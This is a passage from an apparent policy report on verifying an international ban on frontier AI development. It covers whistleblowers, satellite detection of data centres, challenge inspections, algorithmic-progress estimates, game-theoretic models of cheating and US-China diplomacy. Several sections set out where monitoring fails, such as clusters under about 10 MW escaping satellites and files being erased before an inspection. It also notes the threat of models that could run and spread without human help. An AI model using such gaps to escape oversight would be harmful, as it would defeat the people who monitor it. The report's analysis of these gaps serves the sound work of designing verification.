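Scientists also have a practical reason to object, because they rely on open publication to find each other's mistakes. Mark and Scher recount that in 1940 the physicist Leo Szilard and some colleagues decided not to publish a measurement showing that graphite would work well in a nuclear reactor. German scientists got the same measurement wrong and chose heavy water instead, which they could never get enough of. Secrecy may well have slowed the German bomb project, but safety researchers who couldn't see each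 other's results might waste years on a similar mistake.

One answer is to involve scientists in writing the rules. Scher and colleagues cite the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists voluntarily agreed not to carry out certain dangerous genetic experiments. But most biologists could continue their work after Asilomar, whereas a ban on improving general-purpose AI would end many careers. A better precedent for that problem is the International Science and Technology Center, which since 1994 has given former Soviet weapons scientists peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the leading AI companies at around 5,000. Paying each of them $500,000 a year to do something else would cost $2.5 billion a year, far less than the companies spend on chips.

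The automated checks might meet less resistance, because monitoring an AI system raises fewer objections than monitoring a person. But screening AI use would also involve reading what customers type. Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects AI-assisted writing as the writer's own speech. Governments could also misuse this access to spy on their critics.

### Trade secrets

Larkfield's auditors would learn things that its competitors would pay a lot to know. Wasil and colleagues suggest giving inspectors only enough access to confirm that no forbidden training is taking place. The AI reviewer could help by reporting to inspectors that a change contains a new training algorithm without showing them the code. Inspectors would still have to look at some of the code behind the thousand false alarms, and most of that code would be legal and possibly valuable.

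As with the trusted computer for repeating training runs, neither side would want the other to supply the reviewer. So they could run a jointly chosen model on a computer with no outside connection and erase its memory after each review.

METR's work with OpenAI shows what companies currently expect in return for access. METR signed a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report before publication. METR says they informally agreed that OpenAI would review the report only for confidential information, and that the review did not change METR's conclusions. But OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that depended on non-public information, and METR warns readers not to treat its evaluation as formal oversight. A treaty could let Larkfield remove trade secrets from the public report while the verification body received the full text.

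## How would a secret project be found?

Inspectors have a fair chance of catching Larkfield's three engineers because the inspectors already work in the same building, but they have no such advantage with an undeclared laboratory. Scher considers secret data centres the hardest challenge for a research ban, since a hidden project could use them to test ideas and to run AI systems that do the research.

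It is also hard to know what to make of a search that finds nothing. Take a government that sees a 20 percent chance that its rival has a secret project. If its search had a 70 percent chance of finding such a project and finds nothing, the chance that one exists falls to about 7 percent:

- (0.2 × 0.3) ÷ (0.2 × 0.3 + 0.8) ≈ 0.07

If the search had only a 20 percent chance of success, the figure falls to 17 percent, and the government has learned little.

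### What is visible from outside

The equipment that removes a data centre's heat usually stands outdoors, where satellites can photograph it. A data centre with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts (MW). According to Koopmanschap and Barten, it needs only about 2,000 square metres of floor space, but the cooling towers or large chillers it requires look out of place on such a small building. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

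Smaller data centres look more like the buildings around them. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's descriptions with Scher and colleagues' estimates of how fast each size of cluster could reach the ceiling in MIRI's draft treaty.

| H100-equivalents | Power | What stands out | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Power lines, substations and a large cooling plant | Under 3 hours |
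| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling equipment too large for the building | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Little; hotels and supermarkets have similar chillers | 12 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Nothing | About 4 months |

Koopmanschap and Barten base their estimate of what satellites can do on a program by Joshua Clymer that looks for data centres in satellite images. In his test, it recognised every data centre above 10 MW and missed all four smaller ones, the largest of which drew 3.2 MW.

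Electricity records also become less useful as sites get smaller. A data centre draws power steadily day and night, while demand from most commercial buildings falls after closing time. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide above 10 MW, which is probably too low because it misses many Chinese and company-owned sites. Investigators could check each site of that size, along with the cryptocurrency mines and factories that also run around the clock. But a 0.1 MW site would be harder to pick out, because millions of customers are about that size.

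Building permits and company documents can help too. Epoch AI used them, along with satellite images, to confirm the details for its map of large data centres, after finding candidates through public sources and earlier research. Small sites leave less paperwork and employ fewer people who might mention them.

A government can search a rival's territory by satellite without asking, but it needs permission to fly aircraft over the country and the cooperation of local utilities to read their records. If the rival government is itself the suspect, it may refuse both. MIRI's draft would at least forbid members to interfere with each other's satellites or deliberately conceal things from them, so hiding a building would be a violation whatever was inside it. Several nuclear treaties have included the same bans.

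### The breaking point

Koopmanschap and Barten define a measure's enforcement breaking point as the level at which it stops working, expressed in compute or an equivalent such as data centre size. For satellites, this is around 10 MW, or 10,000 H100-equivalents. They find no such point for monitoring chips at known sites, because inspectors can monitor each chip, however few a violation takes, although doing so costs more.

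Whether satellites are good enough therefore depends on what the agreement forbids. Under the table's assumptions, a hidden cluster just below 10,000 H100s would need more than three years to exceed the 10^27 FLOP ceiling that Aguirre and Miotti propose, about twelve days to exceed Al Ramiah's 10^25, and little more than a day to exceed MIRI's 10^24. Satellites could do much to enforce the loosest of these limits, but a violator could exceed the strictest many times over in a data centre that satellites would probably miss.

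The figure of 10,000 is uncertain. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that it rests on a single piece of open research, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. The figure also assumes that nobody is trying to hide the data centre. If somebody is, Koopmanschap and Barten think even a site with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents can't be ruled out, although hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. Scher and colleagues are slightly more optimistic. They expect intelligence services to find clusters of 10,000, but say the prospects for finding clusters of 1,000 are unclear.

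### People who might talk

Below the breaking point, investigators depend mainly on people. Scher lists eight methods for finding covert projects and ranks whistleblowers first. Scher and colleagues rate whistleblowers as very useful to foreign inspectors for clusters of every size, a rating they don't give satellites. The rating seems a little high for the smallest clusters, which may have only a few staff. If each insider independently had a 1 percent chance of reporting the project in a given year, a project with 500 people would have a 99 percent chance of being reported that year, while one with ten people would have about a 10 percent chance.

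Governments can try to raise these odds by paying informants. Scher models this on the American programme for reporting securities fraud, which gives informants 10 to 30 percent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. But that money comes from the offender, and a government running a secret project is unlikely to pay a fine, so somebody else would have to finance the reward. MIRI's draft leaves payments out, partly because a country might regard them as bribes to betray it.

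The draft relies on protection instead. Members would have to offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families, give them travel documents and help them leave. Retaliation would count as a violation of the agreement, and secrecy contracts would not bind anyone reporting a violation. The asylum provision has American precedents. A 1949 law allowed the CIA to bring in up to a hundred defectors a year with their families, and a 1992 law offered up to 750 visas to former Soviet weapons scientists and similar experts. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) can't offer its informants anything comparable, and the Non-Proliferation Treaty does not protect people who report their own government.

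Scher and Thiergart think whistleblower programmes and interviews could be ready in under a year. They add that the reporting channel must withstand intense state surveillance, which may be the hardest part to deliver. Without a safe channel, a promise of asylum would do little for an engineer in a guarded compound.

Baker and colleagues point out that interviews can help because people sometimes reveal a violation by accident. An employee might mention a colleague's transfer to a site that doesn't officially exist. To protect other secrets, they suggest limiting the questions to a narrow list agreed in advance, but this also makes such slips less likely. Scher suggests that an official from the researcher's own country might oversee the interview to prevent misconduct. That is a reasonable safeguard against bullying by foreign inspectors, but it would also put a representative of the suspected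 government in the room.

Scher ranks lie detectors much lower. The CIA and the National Security Agency require polygraph tests for all their staff, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. Scher would use the results only as a reason to look further. He ranks sting operations last. Investigators would pose as recruiters for a secret project, or as buyers of illegal chips, and see who responded. Stings could work against private groups, but running one in another country would cause a diplomatic row if it were discovered.

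### Intelligence and search warrants

Spies and intercepted messages might reveal a project that no employee reports. Scher distinguishes between watching organisations already known to have the skills and looking for ones nobody has considered. Financial records can help with both, because a hidden team may rent chips or hire specialists. Wasil and colleagues also list customs data, which could show where hardware and raw materials have gone.

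Scher expects AI research to be harder to detect than past weapons programmes, because it needs relatively few chips and has little other physical presence. Once investigators have a suspect, though, they may find written evidence by searching offices and computers, because researchers need to record their ideas and results.

A search by the local police would not reassure anyone if the local government were behind the project. Scher therefore suggests international warrants, perhaps approved by an international judge accepted by the host country. Under MIRI's draft, governments could also request a challenge inspection by inspectors acceptable to both sides. The host would have 24 hours to open the site, and during that time others could watch it and search people and vehicles leaving it. The host could not empty a large data centre in a day without anyone noticing, but it could easily erase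 files.

### How many people could advance the frontier?

Interviews and surveillance are more practical if only a few people have the necessary skills. Scher and colleagues estimated the number by counting the contributors named in announcements and technical papers for six models:

- Gemini 1.5: 1,135
- Llama 3: 559
- GPT-5: 470
- DeepSeek-V3: 199
- Qwen3: 177
- Kimi K2: 168

The total is 2,708, but Anthropic, xAI and some others don't publish enough to be counted, so Scher and colleagues raised the figure to about 5,000 technical staff at the leading companies. The group that matters may be much smaller. David Luan, then head of an Amazon AI laboratory, said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a huge amount of compute to develop a frontier model. By contrast, about 70,000 people attend the top AI conferences, and tens of millions may have some basic technical knowledge.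 Scher estimates the relevant group at thousands to tens of thousands.

These figures are rough because a contributor list includes people who did one small job and leaves out those who resigned the year before. But they are good enough to show that interviewing everyone is feasible. If each interview took an inspector two working days, including preparation, about 45 inspectors could interview 5,000 people once a year. Interviewing 50,000 people would take about 450 inspectors, more than the IAEA had in 2021.

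Inspectors could also treat the disappearance of AI researchers as a possible sign of a secret project. MIRI's draft would track whether former AI researchers were employed and where. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American journals had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and concluded that the Americans were working on a bomb. A few dozen AI experts who all left their jobs for an unnamed employer might raise similar suspicions. Tracking researchers would work less well against a project that trained its own young researchers, or that left most of the research to AI.

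### Could a small group get anywhere?

A tiny hidden team matters only if it can make real progress. Barnett's *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) estimates that about half of the new methods in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 needed no more than roughly eight H100s. Barnett listed 36 innovations used in the initial training of the two models, including some inherited from earlier models. For each, he added up the compute used in the original paper's experiments and noted the hardware.

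The most famous item on the list is the Transformer, the 2017 design behind nearly all of today's language models. Its inventors used eight older chips that together had less than a tenth of the computing power of one H100. The experiments in their paper took about 4×10^19 FLOP in total, which a single H100 could perform in about a day.

Barnett's result is less precise than it sounds. His table gives the hardware for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and the missing ones include several that used the most compute. He also counts only the experiments in the published papers, which leaves out failed attempts and unpublished work at companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. His figures therefore understate the compute used. However, the original researchers had little reason to use less. A team with eight H100s could perform about 1.3×10^23 operations in a year, more than the total for all but three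 of the innovations. It still couldn't develop some of them, because methods for coordinating many chips have to be tested on many chips.

The compute used to develop each innovation has also been growing, by about 2.5-fold a year excluding innovations that used hardly any. If the trends continue, Barnett expects a typical innovation in 2028 to take about 1,000 H100s. That would make innovating harder for a team with eight, but a cluster of 1,000 is still only a tenth of the size that satellites can reliably find.

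The results in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) are more encouraging for inspectors. An earlier study had estimated that better methods made language models 22,000 times more efficient to train between 2012 and 2023. Gundlach's team removed improvements from a small modern model and measured how much more compute it needed to reach the same performance. Together, the improvements they tested made less than a tenfold difference. Adding others from the literature brought the total to less than a hundredfold, far below the earlier estimate.

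To explain the gap, the researchers trained Transformers and LSTMs, an older kind of language model, at a range of sizes. The Transformer's advantage grew with scale, from about eightfold at a modest level of performance to 29-fold at a higher one. Extrapolating to the training runs of 2023, they estimated that switching to early Transformers gave a 352-fold gain. A better rule for dividing compute between a larger model and more training data added another factor of 3.7. Because such gains multiply, the paper compares them on a logarithmic scale, where these two changes account for 88 percent of the progress the researchers could reconstruct.

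A small team might therefore make an important discovery without realising it. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* gives the example of multi-query attention, a way of saving memory that researchers introduced in 2019 and tested mainly on small models. Memory was not a serious problem for those models, so the benefit was easy to miss, but it became crucial as models grew.

The two studies are more compatible than they first appear. The Transformer took little compute to invent, but most of its value appeared only at large scale. Even discovering the rule for dividing compute took a lot of it, about 10^23 FLOP in Barnett's table, or some ten months' work for eight H100s. Scher cites Gundlach and colleagues to support his point that a team pushing the frontier eventually needs more chips.

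This is probably right, but "more chips" may still be too few to detect by satellite. Gundlach and colleagues calculated the 352-fold gain for training runs of about 1.3×10^22 FLOP. A thousand H100s could perform a hundred times as many operations in a month. A hidden group with that many chips would be well past the scale at which the Transformer's advantage became enormous, though still far behind the largest companies. The extrapolation is also long, because the models in the experiments had at most 29 million weights, thousands of times fewer than a frontier model, and the study leaves out methods developed since 2023.

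### What happened with secret weapons programmes

The Soviet Union signed the treaty banning biological weapons in 1972 and then greatly expanded its programme to make them. Much of the work took place in Biopreparat, an organisation that officially made civilian medicines. The treaty had no inspectors. Western governments became suspicious, especially after an anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk killed more than sixty people in 1979 and the Soviet government blamed bad meat. But satellite pictures could not show what scientists were doing indoors, and Western governments learned the scale of the programme only when a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected to Britain in 1989.

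A closed state can evidently keep a large number of people quiet for a long time. The Soviet programme employed tens of thousands of people. If the average over those fifteen years was 20,000, it produced one such defector in 300,000 person-years of work. At that rate, a secret AI project with 500 staff would produce one every 600 years on average. The comparison is too pessimistic in some ways, because Soviet scientists could rarely travel and most knew only their own part of the work. Scher and colleagues also expect some insiders to fear superintelligence, which would give them a personal reason to report the project.

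Inspections of declared sites can miss a secret project, as they did in Iraq. In the 1980s, IAEA inspectors regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear facilities and found nothing wrong. After the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors with much stronger powers discovered a large secret effort to enrich uranium for a bomb. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, a complex the IAEA had been visiting.

Even with the stronger powers, inspectors did not find everything at once. Until 1995, Iraq denied having made biological weapons. By then, inspectors had learned from trade records that it had imported tens of tonnes of the nutrients used to grow bacteria, far more than its hospitals could need. Iraq admitted much more after Saddam Hussein's son-in-law, who had run the weapons programmes, fled to Jordan that August. The use of trade records is an encouraging precedent for tracing chips through sales.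 But the inspectors needed four years, even in a defeated country under sanctions, and nobody could impose such conditions on the United States or China.

In 2003, the American and British governments made the opposite mistake when they said that Iraq still had chemical and biological weapons and went to war. United Nations inspectors had been back in the country for months without finding any stockpiles, and the occupying forces didn't find any either. One important source for the claims was an Iraqi engineer who had sought asylum in Germany and invented a story about mobile weapons laboratories. Asylum and rewards encourage honest witnesses, but they also give people a reason to make things up. An agreement that allows military action against a suspected project needs some way to check a witness's story before anyone acts on it.

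The IAEA has improved its methods since the Iraqi failure. A model agreement approved in 1997 lets it look for undeclared nuclear material in more places and lets its inspectors wipe surfaces for traces of uranium. A deleted AI training run leaves no such residue. The agency still depends on others for leads. Baker and colleagues note that it has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies rather than through its own work. For example, governments gave it satellite images and documents on Iran's undeclared enrichment.

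Inspectors with a good lead can still be refused access. In 1993, the IAEA used intelligence about North Korea's plutonium to demand a special inspection of two sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, and in 2006 it tested a bomb.

The Chemical Weapons Convention was supposed to prevent such refusals. Since 1997, any member has been able to demand a challenge inspection in another member's territory, and the host has no right to refuse. According to Scher, no government has ever used this power. This may be partly because the threat alone deters cheating, but governments have also accused each other of serious violations without demanding an inspection. Britain, for instance, did not request one after blaming Russia for the 2018 nerve-agent attack in Salisbury, England. A government that demands an inspection risks public embarrassment if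 the inspectors find nothing, and may invite a similar demand in return. Those risks would be at least as great for Washington or Beijing under MIRI's draft, where the suspected government could also veto the visit.

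## How long would the monitoring keep working?

Inspectors' job would get harder every year, even if the United States and China never blocked an inspection. MIRI's draft lets anyone train a model with less than 10^22 FLOP without telling the authorities, because models trained with so little compute have so far appeared harmless. As training methods improve, the same compute produces a more capable model, so an unchanged limit would prevent less each year, even with perfect enforcement.

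### How fast do methods improve?

Researchers measure this by how much less compute a developer needs each year to reach the same level of ability. They usually call it algorithmic progress, although it includes better training data. The threefold figure that Scher and colleagues use comes from a 2024 study of models released between 2012 and 2023. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by an international panel of experts, estimates the improvement at roughly two- to sixfold a year.

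Other estimates are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) looks at models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, the author drew a trend line through the models that had reached it with the least compute so far. The compute needed fell 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold a year on an average weighted toward the levels the author trusted most. The author forecast a 20-fold fall for the following year, with an 80 percent chance of a figure between 2 and 200.

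Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, gives a best guess of tenfold in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, with an 80 percent range of 2 to 50. He warns that his guess might change from day to day. Developers rarely publish how much compute they used, and a model can do well on a test because its makers trained it for that test. Comparing only a handful of models can also produce absurd results. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) warns that its own method, used carelessly, could show a 5^12-fold improvement (about 244 million-fold) in a year.

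At the low end, *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach) finds an improvement of about 1.6-fold a year when the training data and model size stay the same. This estimate excludes improvements in data, which a violator could also use.

### What a fixed limit loses

Suppose a model takes 10^24 FLOP to train today, the ceiling in MIRI's draft. The time until an equally capable model takes only 10^22 depends on the yearly improvement:

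- at threefold: ln 100 ÷ ln 3 ≈ 4.2 years
- at sixfold: ln 100 ÷ ln 6 ≈ 2.6 years

| Estimate | Yearly improvement | Time from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach, same data and model size | 1.6-fold | 9.8 years |
| The 2024 study | 3-fold | 4.2 years |
| Top of the safety report's range | 6-fold | 2.6 years |
| Ho's best guess | 10-fold | 2 years |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 1.7 years |
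| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 1.1 years |

By then, a developer could train the model without telling anyone. Based on Scher and colleagues' figures, the training run would take about a week instead of two years on 16 H100s, the largest cluster that the draft leaves unmonitored.

Governments could lower the limits as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues expect the technical body to learn roughly how fast methods are improving by monitoring the medium-sized runs that their draft permits. But if methods improved threefold a year, the ceiling would have to fall to about 3.3×10^23 FLOP after one year, which would outlaw the hypothetical protein model. The limit of 16 unmonitored chips would fall to five after one year and to less than one after three. Inspectors would eventually have to monitor home computers, which Scher and colleagues doubt is possible and consider morally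 undesirable.

### Slowing the research

MIRI's draft restricts research to bring the rate down. How far it would fall depends on how much work continued illegally and how much that work achieved. Scher informally guesses that the remaining effort would be 1 to 10 percent of the earlier level.

If a tenth of the effort produced a tenth of the progress, the fall from 10^24 to 10^22 FLOP would take 42 years instead of 4.2. That is probably too optimistic, because researchers often duplicate each other's work and a smaller group might concentrate on the best ideas. If progress instead followed the square root of effort, it would slow to about a third of its current rate, and the fall would take 13 years. That would still be a large gain for a policy that failed to stop one researcher in ten. But both estimates depend only on the total amount of effort, and a government could put the best remaining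 researchers into one secret project.

Progress can also come in jumps. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the Transformer alone cut the compute needed by a factor of 7.2, or about two years' progress at the usual rate. One discovery of that size would shorten the 13 years to less than eight. Steady progress would give inspectors time to notice that the limits were becoming too loose, but a jump might give them almost none.

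### When AI systems do the research

All this assumes that people do most of the research. Once AI systems can do it, a secret project could run with enough compute and hardly any staff, so it would be much less likely to produce a whistleblower. Interviewing and tracking researchers would also reveal less, because few of them would have to disappear from their old jobs.

Inspectors would then have to rely more on finding chips and controlling access to model weights. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that developers may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train a frontier model but only a few to run it. If one copy needed eight chips, a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips could run 125 copies continuously and would probably go undetected by satellites. The weights of the best openly available models take up about a terabyte, so they fit on a portable drive.

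One answer is to prevent such models from existing. Scher suggests that an agreement might limit computer code to 5 percent of a model's training data and require a low score on tests of AI research. A low score would be weak evidence that a model can't do the research, because nobody can yet establish an upper limit on a model's abilities. Another answer is to guard the weights, but Scher doubts companies could protect them from a well-resourced government.

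Automation appears to be advancing quickly, judging by the companies' own figures. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that its Claude models "led" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August, up from less than 1 percent in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. The same month, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, and Help Net Security reported that the system had needed human help on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks it completed successfully.

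Outside evidence is more mixed. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave AI agents the questions behind two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. Epoch AI's *AI software progress* reports that contributors to Codex, OpenAI's programming assistant, added code that represented a very high level of effort on about 8 percent of working days in the second quarter of 2026, up from about 2 percent a year earlier. That is a clear increase, but it doesn't measure progress in discovering better training methods.

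### A clock for agreements

Growing compute could also undermine an agreement, even if nobody discovered a better method. In *Agreements Have a Clock* (November 2026), Li Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, modelled how long two rival countries would have reason to keep a pause. The paper responds to a plan by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, in which the United States and China pause frontier development in 2035 and restart in 2040.

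Gan's model has a leader and a follower that is six months behind. Both agree to stop improving their models for 36 months while they continue safety research. Each must decide whether to keep the agreement or advance in secret. If a country catches the other cheating in time, it restarts its own programme and the two race. Gan gives each outcome a value:

- both pause: 2.5 for each country
- one cheats and the other does not respond in time: 3.2 for the cheat and 0.6 for the other
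- both race: 1 for each country

Without monitoring, each country does better by cheating, whatever the other does. With monitoring, the honest country has a probability p of detecting cheating in time. A cheating country's expected payoff is then p × 1 + (1 − p) × 3.2, which equals the 2.5 from cooperating when p is about 0.32. Inspectors therefore have to catch roughly one cheat in three to deter cheating. Monitoring is worth at most 1.5 to each country, the difference between a shared pause and a race.

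The time available for catching a cheat shrinks during the pause, because Gan assumes that both countries keep adding chips and that compute doubles every six months. A follower that cheats from the first day needs 12 months to catch up with the halted leader, but one that starts after a year needs only 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7. The leader is as far ahead as before, but inspectors have to work faster to have the same chance of discovering the cheating in time, which costs more. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls below 6.9 months after 18.9 months of the pause. From then on, the necessary monitoring costs more than 1.5, and both countries would rather race.

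| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation pays |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do equal safety research, and inspectors verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

Equal safety research helps because it makes the pause safer and so more valuable to both countries, but it doesn't slow a country that cheats. The 31.8-month figure for cheaper monitoring is the point where the model stops applying, because by then the pause would end before a cheating country could catch up.

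The assumptions deserve more attention than the exact number of months, which means little because Gan chose illustrative values and says that no evidence guides some of the most important ones.

Catching one cheat in three may make cheating not worth the risk, but two out of three attempts would still succeed. People who want a ban because superintelligence might kill everyone would hardly accept that. Under Gan's assumptions, a 90 percent chance of catching a cheat within 12 months would cost each country about 5.2, more than three times what it would be willing to pay, so the agreement would fail on the first day.

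The threat to restart may not be believable either. In the scenario behind Gan's model, a race at full speed ends in catastrophe 80 percent of the time. A leader that believed this would rather keep waiting than race, so no amount of monitoring would deter the follower. After about six months of safety research, a race becomes safe enough for the threat to work, but cooperation is then worthwhile only until month 10.4. Gan leaves out other responses, such as sanctions, that might deter cheating without a race.

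Gan also assumes that an agreement can't change how fast compute grows. MIRI's draft would send all new AI chips to monitored sites, where a secret project could not easily use them. If the cheater's compute stopped growing, the time to respond would stop shrinking. But Gan assumes that inspectors never raise a false alarm and that no better methods emerge while both sides comply. If either assumption is wrong, a real agreement could fail sooner.

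The gain from cheating is also unclear. In the main example, the follower overtakes the leader's halted models, but the leader restarts on schedule and still reaches the most advanced level first, in month 39.6. Cheating is worth 3.2 only if a temporary lead is valuable in itself, perhaps because the follower could use it to attack.

### What governments could lose by waiting

Gan measures time from the start of an agreement, but Barnett is concerned with the years before one. *The Closing Window* examines whether governments that do not want to stop AI development today could still do so later. It lists 15 ways they might lose that option, including the spread of untracked chips, better methods for training across many small sites, and an economy that has come to depend on AI.

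Barnett considers some of these much harder to reverse than others. A government that refuses inspections can change its mind, and engineers can repair a monitoring system that somebody has learned to evade, but nobody can make a published training method secret again. Barnett rates five of the 15 as almost impossible to reverse: continued algorithmic progress, new approaches to AI, the development of a catastrophically dangerous model, the release of such a model, and the release of a model that can operate and spread without human help.

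Even a model that stays inside one company is hard to contain, because nobody knows how to prove that its owner has deleted it. Developers routinely save many copies during training and spread them across many chips. If the model could automate AI research, inspectors would have to watch every cluster able to run it, including small ones. Barnett therefore thinks preventing the training of such a model would be much easier than containing it afterwards.

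Barnett can't say when it will be too late, because nobody knows how many untracked chips are too many or how to measure whether a model has become dangerous enough. The paper therefore recommends that governments act early by tracking chips, keeping their production concentrated, funding monitoring research, requiring developers to report what their models can do, and exchanging information with rivals. These measures wouldn't stop AI development, and Barnett expects their costs to be relatively small.

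An argument for early action that gives no date is hard to test, because it would have applied three years ago and could apply just as well in ten years, whether or not the danger had grown. It also doesn't show that every measure has only minor drawbacks. Barnett, for example, suggests restricting small buyers' direct purchases of AI chips and encouraging them to rent computing power instead, which would make universities and start-ups more dependent on a few large companies. The case for registering chips is stronger, because a register would be useful even if governments never agreed on a ban.

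### Why the limits might last longer

The studies that found rapid progress cover years in which developers also greatly increased their use of compute. Gundlach and colleagues argue that this growth, rather than a steady stream of new ideas, may explain most of the measured improvement, because the most important methods bring larger gains in larger training runs. If so, a cap on compute would also stop much of the progress that could undermine the cap. In a review published by Epoch AI, University of Chicago researchers similarly found that the largest advances had historically needed a lot of compute to develop and test.

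Ho takes the argument seriously but thinks it rests on a very long extrapolation from small experiments. He also notes that models improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which better data seems to explain more easily. A ban might not stop data from improving. MIRI's draft lets people keep using existing models, and a developer could use a strong one to train a small one. In an early example that Ho cites, the small model kept 97 percent of the larger model's abilities and took only 3 percent as much compute to train. This method has limits, because under a ban there would be no new, stronger models to train from.

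Monitoring could improve as well, since built-in chip meters might become widespread between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. If efficiency tripled every year, a model that takes 10^24 FLOP today would need only 10^22 by early 2031, before the meters were ready. At Gundlach's rate of 1.6-fold a year, the same drop would take until late 2036.

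## Would governments agree to it and enforce it?

Better chip meters would be useless if the United States and China refused to allow them. Each government would have to give up something it wants in return for a promise from a rival it distrusts. Whether it would do so depends largely on what it thinks either side could gain by breaking the agreement.

### Two rivals and four outcomes

Suppose countries A and B have agreed to stop working on superintelligence, and each can either comply or build it in secret. The table gives invented values for each outcome, with A's first.

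| | B stops | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| A stops | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A builds | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B stops, A gets 4 by building and 3 by stopping. If B builds, A gets 1 by building and nothing by stopping. A does better by building, whatever B does, and the same is true of B, so both build and get 1 each, although both would have preferred 3. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

Verification makes secret building riskier. Suppose B has a probability p of detecting A's project in time and restarting its own, which leaves both countries racing. Other governments also impose a penalty worth s, so A ends up with 1 − s. Cheating then brings A no gain if:

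- p × (1 − s) + (1 − p) × 4 ≤ 3, which means p ≥ 1 ÷ (3 + s)

Inspectors have to catch one cheat in three if there is no penalty, about the same as in Gan's model, but only one in five if the penalty is 2. In theory, governments could therefore make up for weak inspections with severe penalties. But the penalties would have to be believable, and sanctions also hurt the country that imposes them.

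The payoff of 4 for building alone applies only if the builder keeps control of what it builds. A government that feared losing control would choose a lower number. If each 4 in the table becomes a 2, A prefers to stop if B stops too, but still prefers racing to falling behind. A then mainly needs reassurance that B has stopped. If A thinks the probability of that is q, it expects 3q from stopping and 2q + (1 − q) from building, so it should stop when q is above one half. Inspections could raise q above one half without any threat of punishment.

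A government convinced that a superintelligence would kill everyone wouldn't build one, whatever its rival did. Andrea Miotti of ControlAI comes close to this view in an essay in the online magazine Persuasion, where he argues that no country has an interest in anyone, itself included, developing a technology that could overpower every government. If all leaders agreed with him, inspectors would only have to worry about reckless developers. Much of the political dispute about a ban is therefore about how dangerous a superintelligence would be.

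### Where Washington and Beijing stand

At a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Trump said the United States opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of the technology, which he called "almost completely good", according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. He added that it had some bad elements and that people had to watch it. After meeting Xi Jinping, he said minimal safeguards would be a good thing. When asked what these would be, he replied that he and Xi hadn't discussed definitions, according to iDNES.cz's Czech news report *Americký prezident Donald Trump se svým čínským protějškem Si Ťin-pchingem hovořil*.

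At the same summit, Xi called for the two countries to deal with security risks together and keep AI under human control, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). China wants the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI, as its foreign ministry repeated in Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026). This position commits China to very little, though it sounds more favourable to a treaty than Trump's. In 2025, the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel on AI and an annual dialogue on governing it, but neither can inspect anything. China and the United States could each veto any enforcement by the Security Council.

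The US and Chinese governments have at least begun to talk about AI. China's commerce ministry said they held a first dialogue on it during trade negotiations in September (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). The White House then promised that the new "Super Intelligence Dialogue" would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI in person that month, but neither government appears to have announced a separate session of the dialogue. China's account of the summit included a promise of greater cooperation on AI, but the leaders announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row*).

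The clearest result concerns weapons. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi both wanted humans involved in every military decision that uses AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But VOA points out that no written statement from the talks mentions this, so neither side can easily accuse the other of breaking the agreement.

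Even the planned US-China channel for AI incidents needs groundwork. The policy analyst Paul Triolo explains in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that each government would first have to require its companies to report serious incidents, and that the two would then have to agree which ones to pass on. American state laws on incident reporting could help, but they don't cover many of the incidents that might alarm Beijing.

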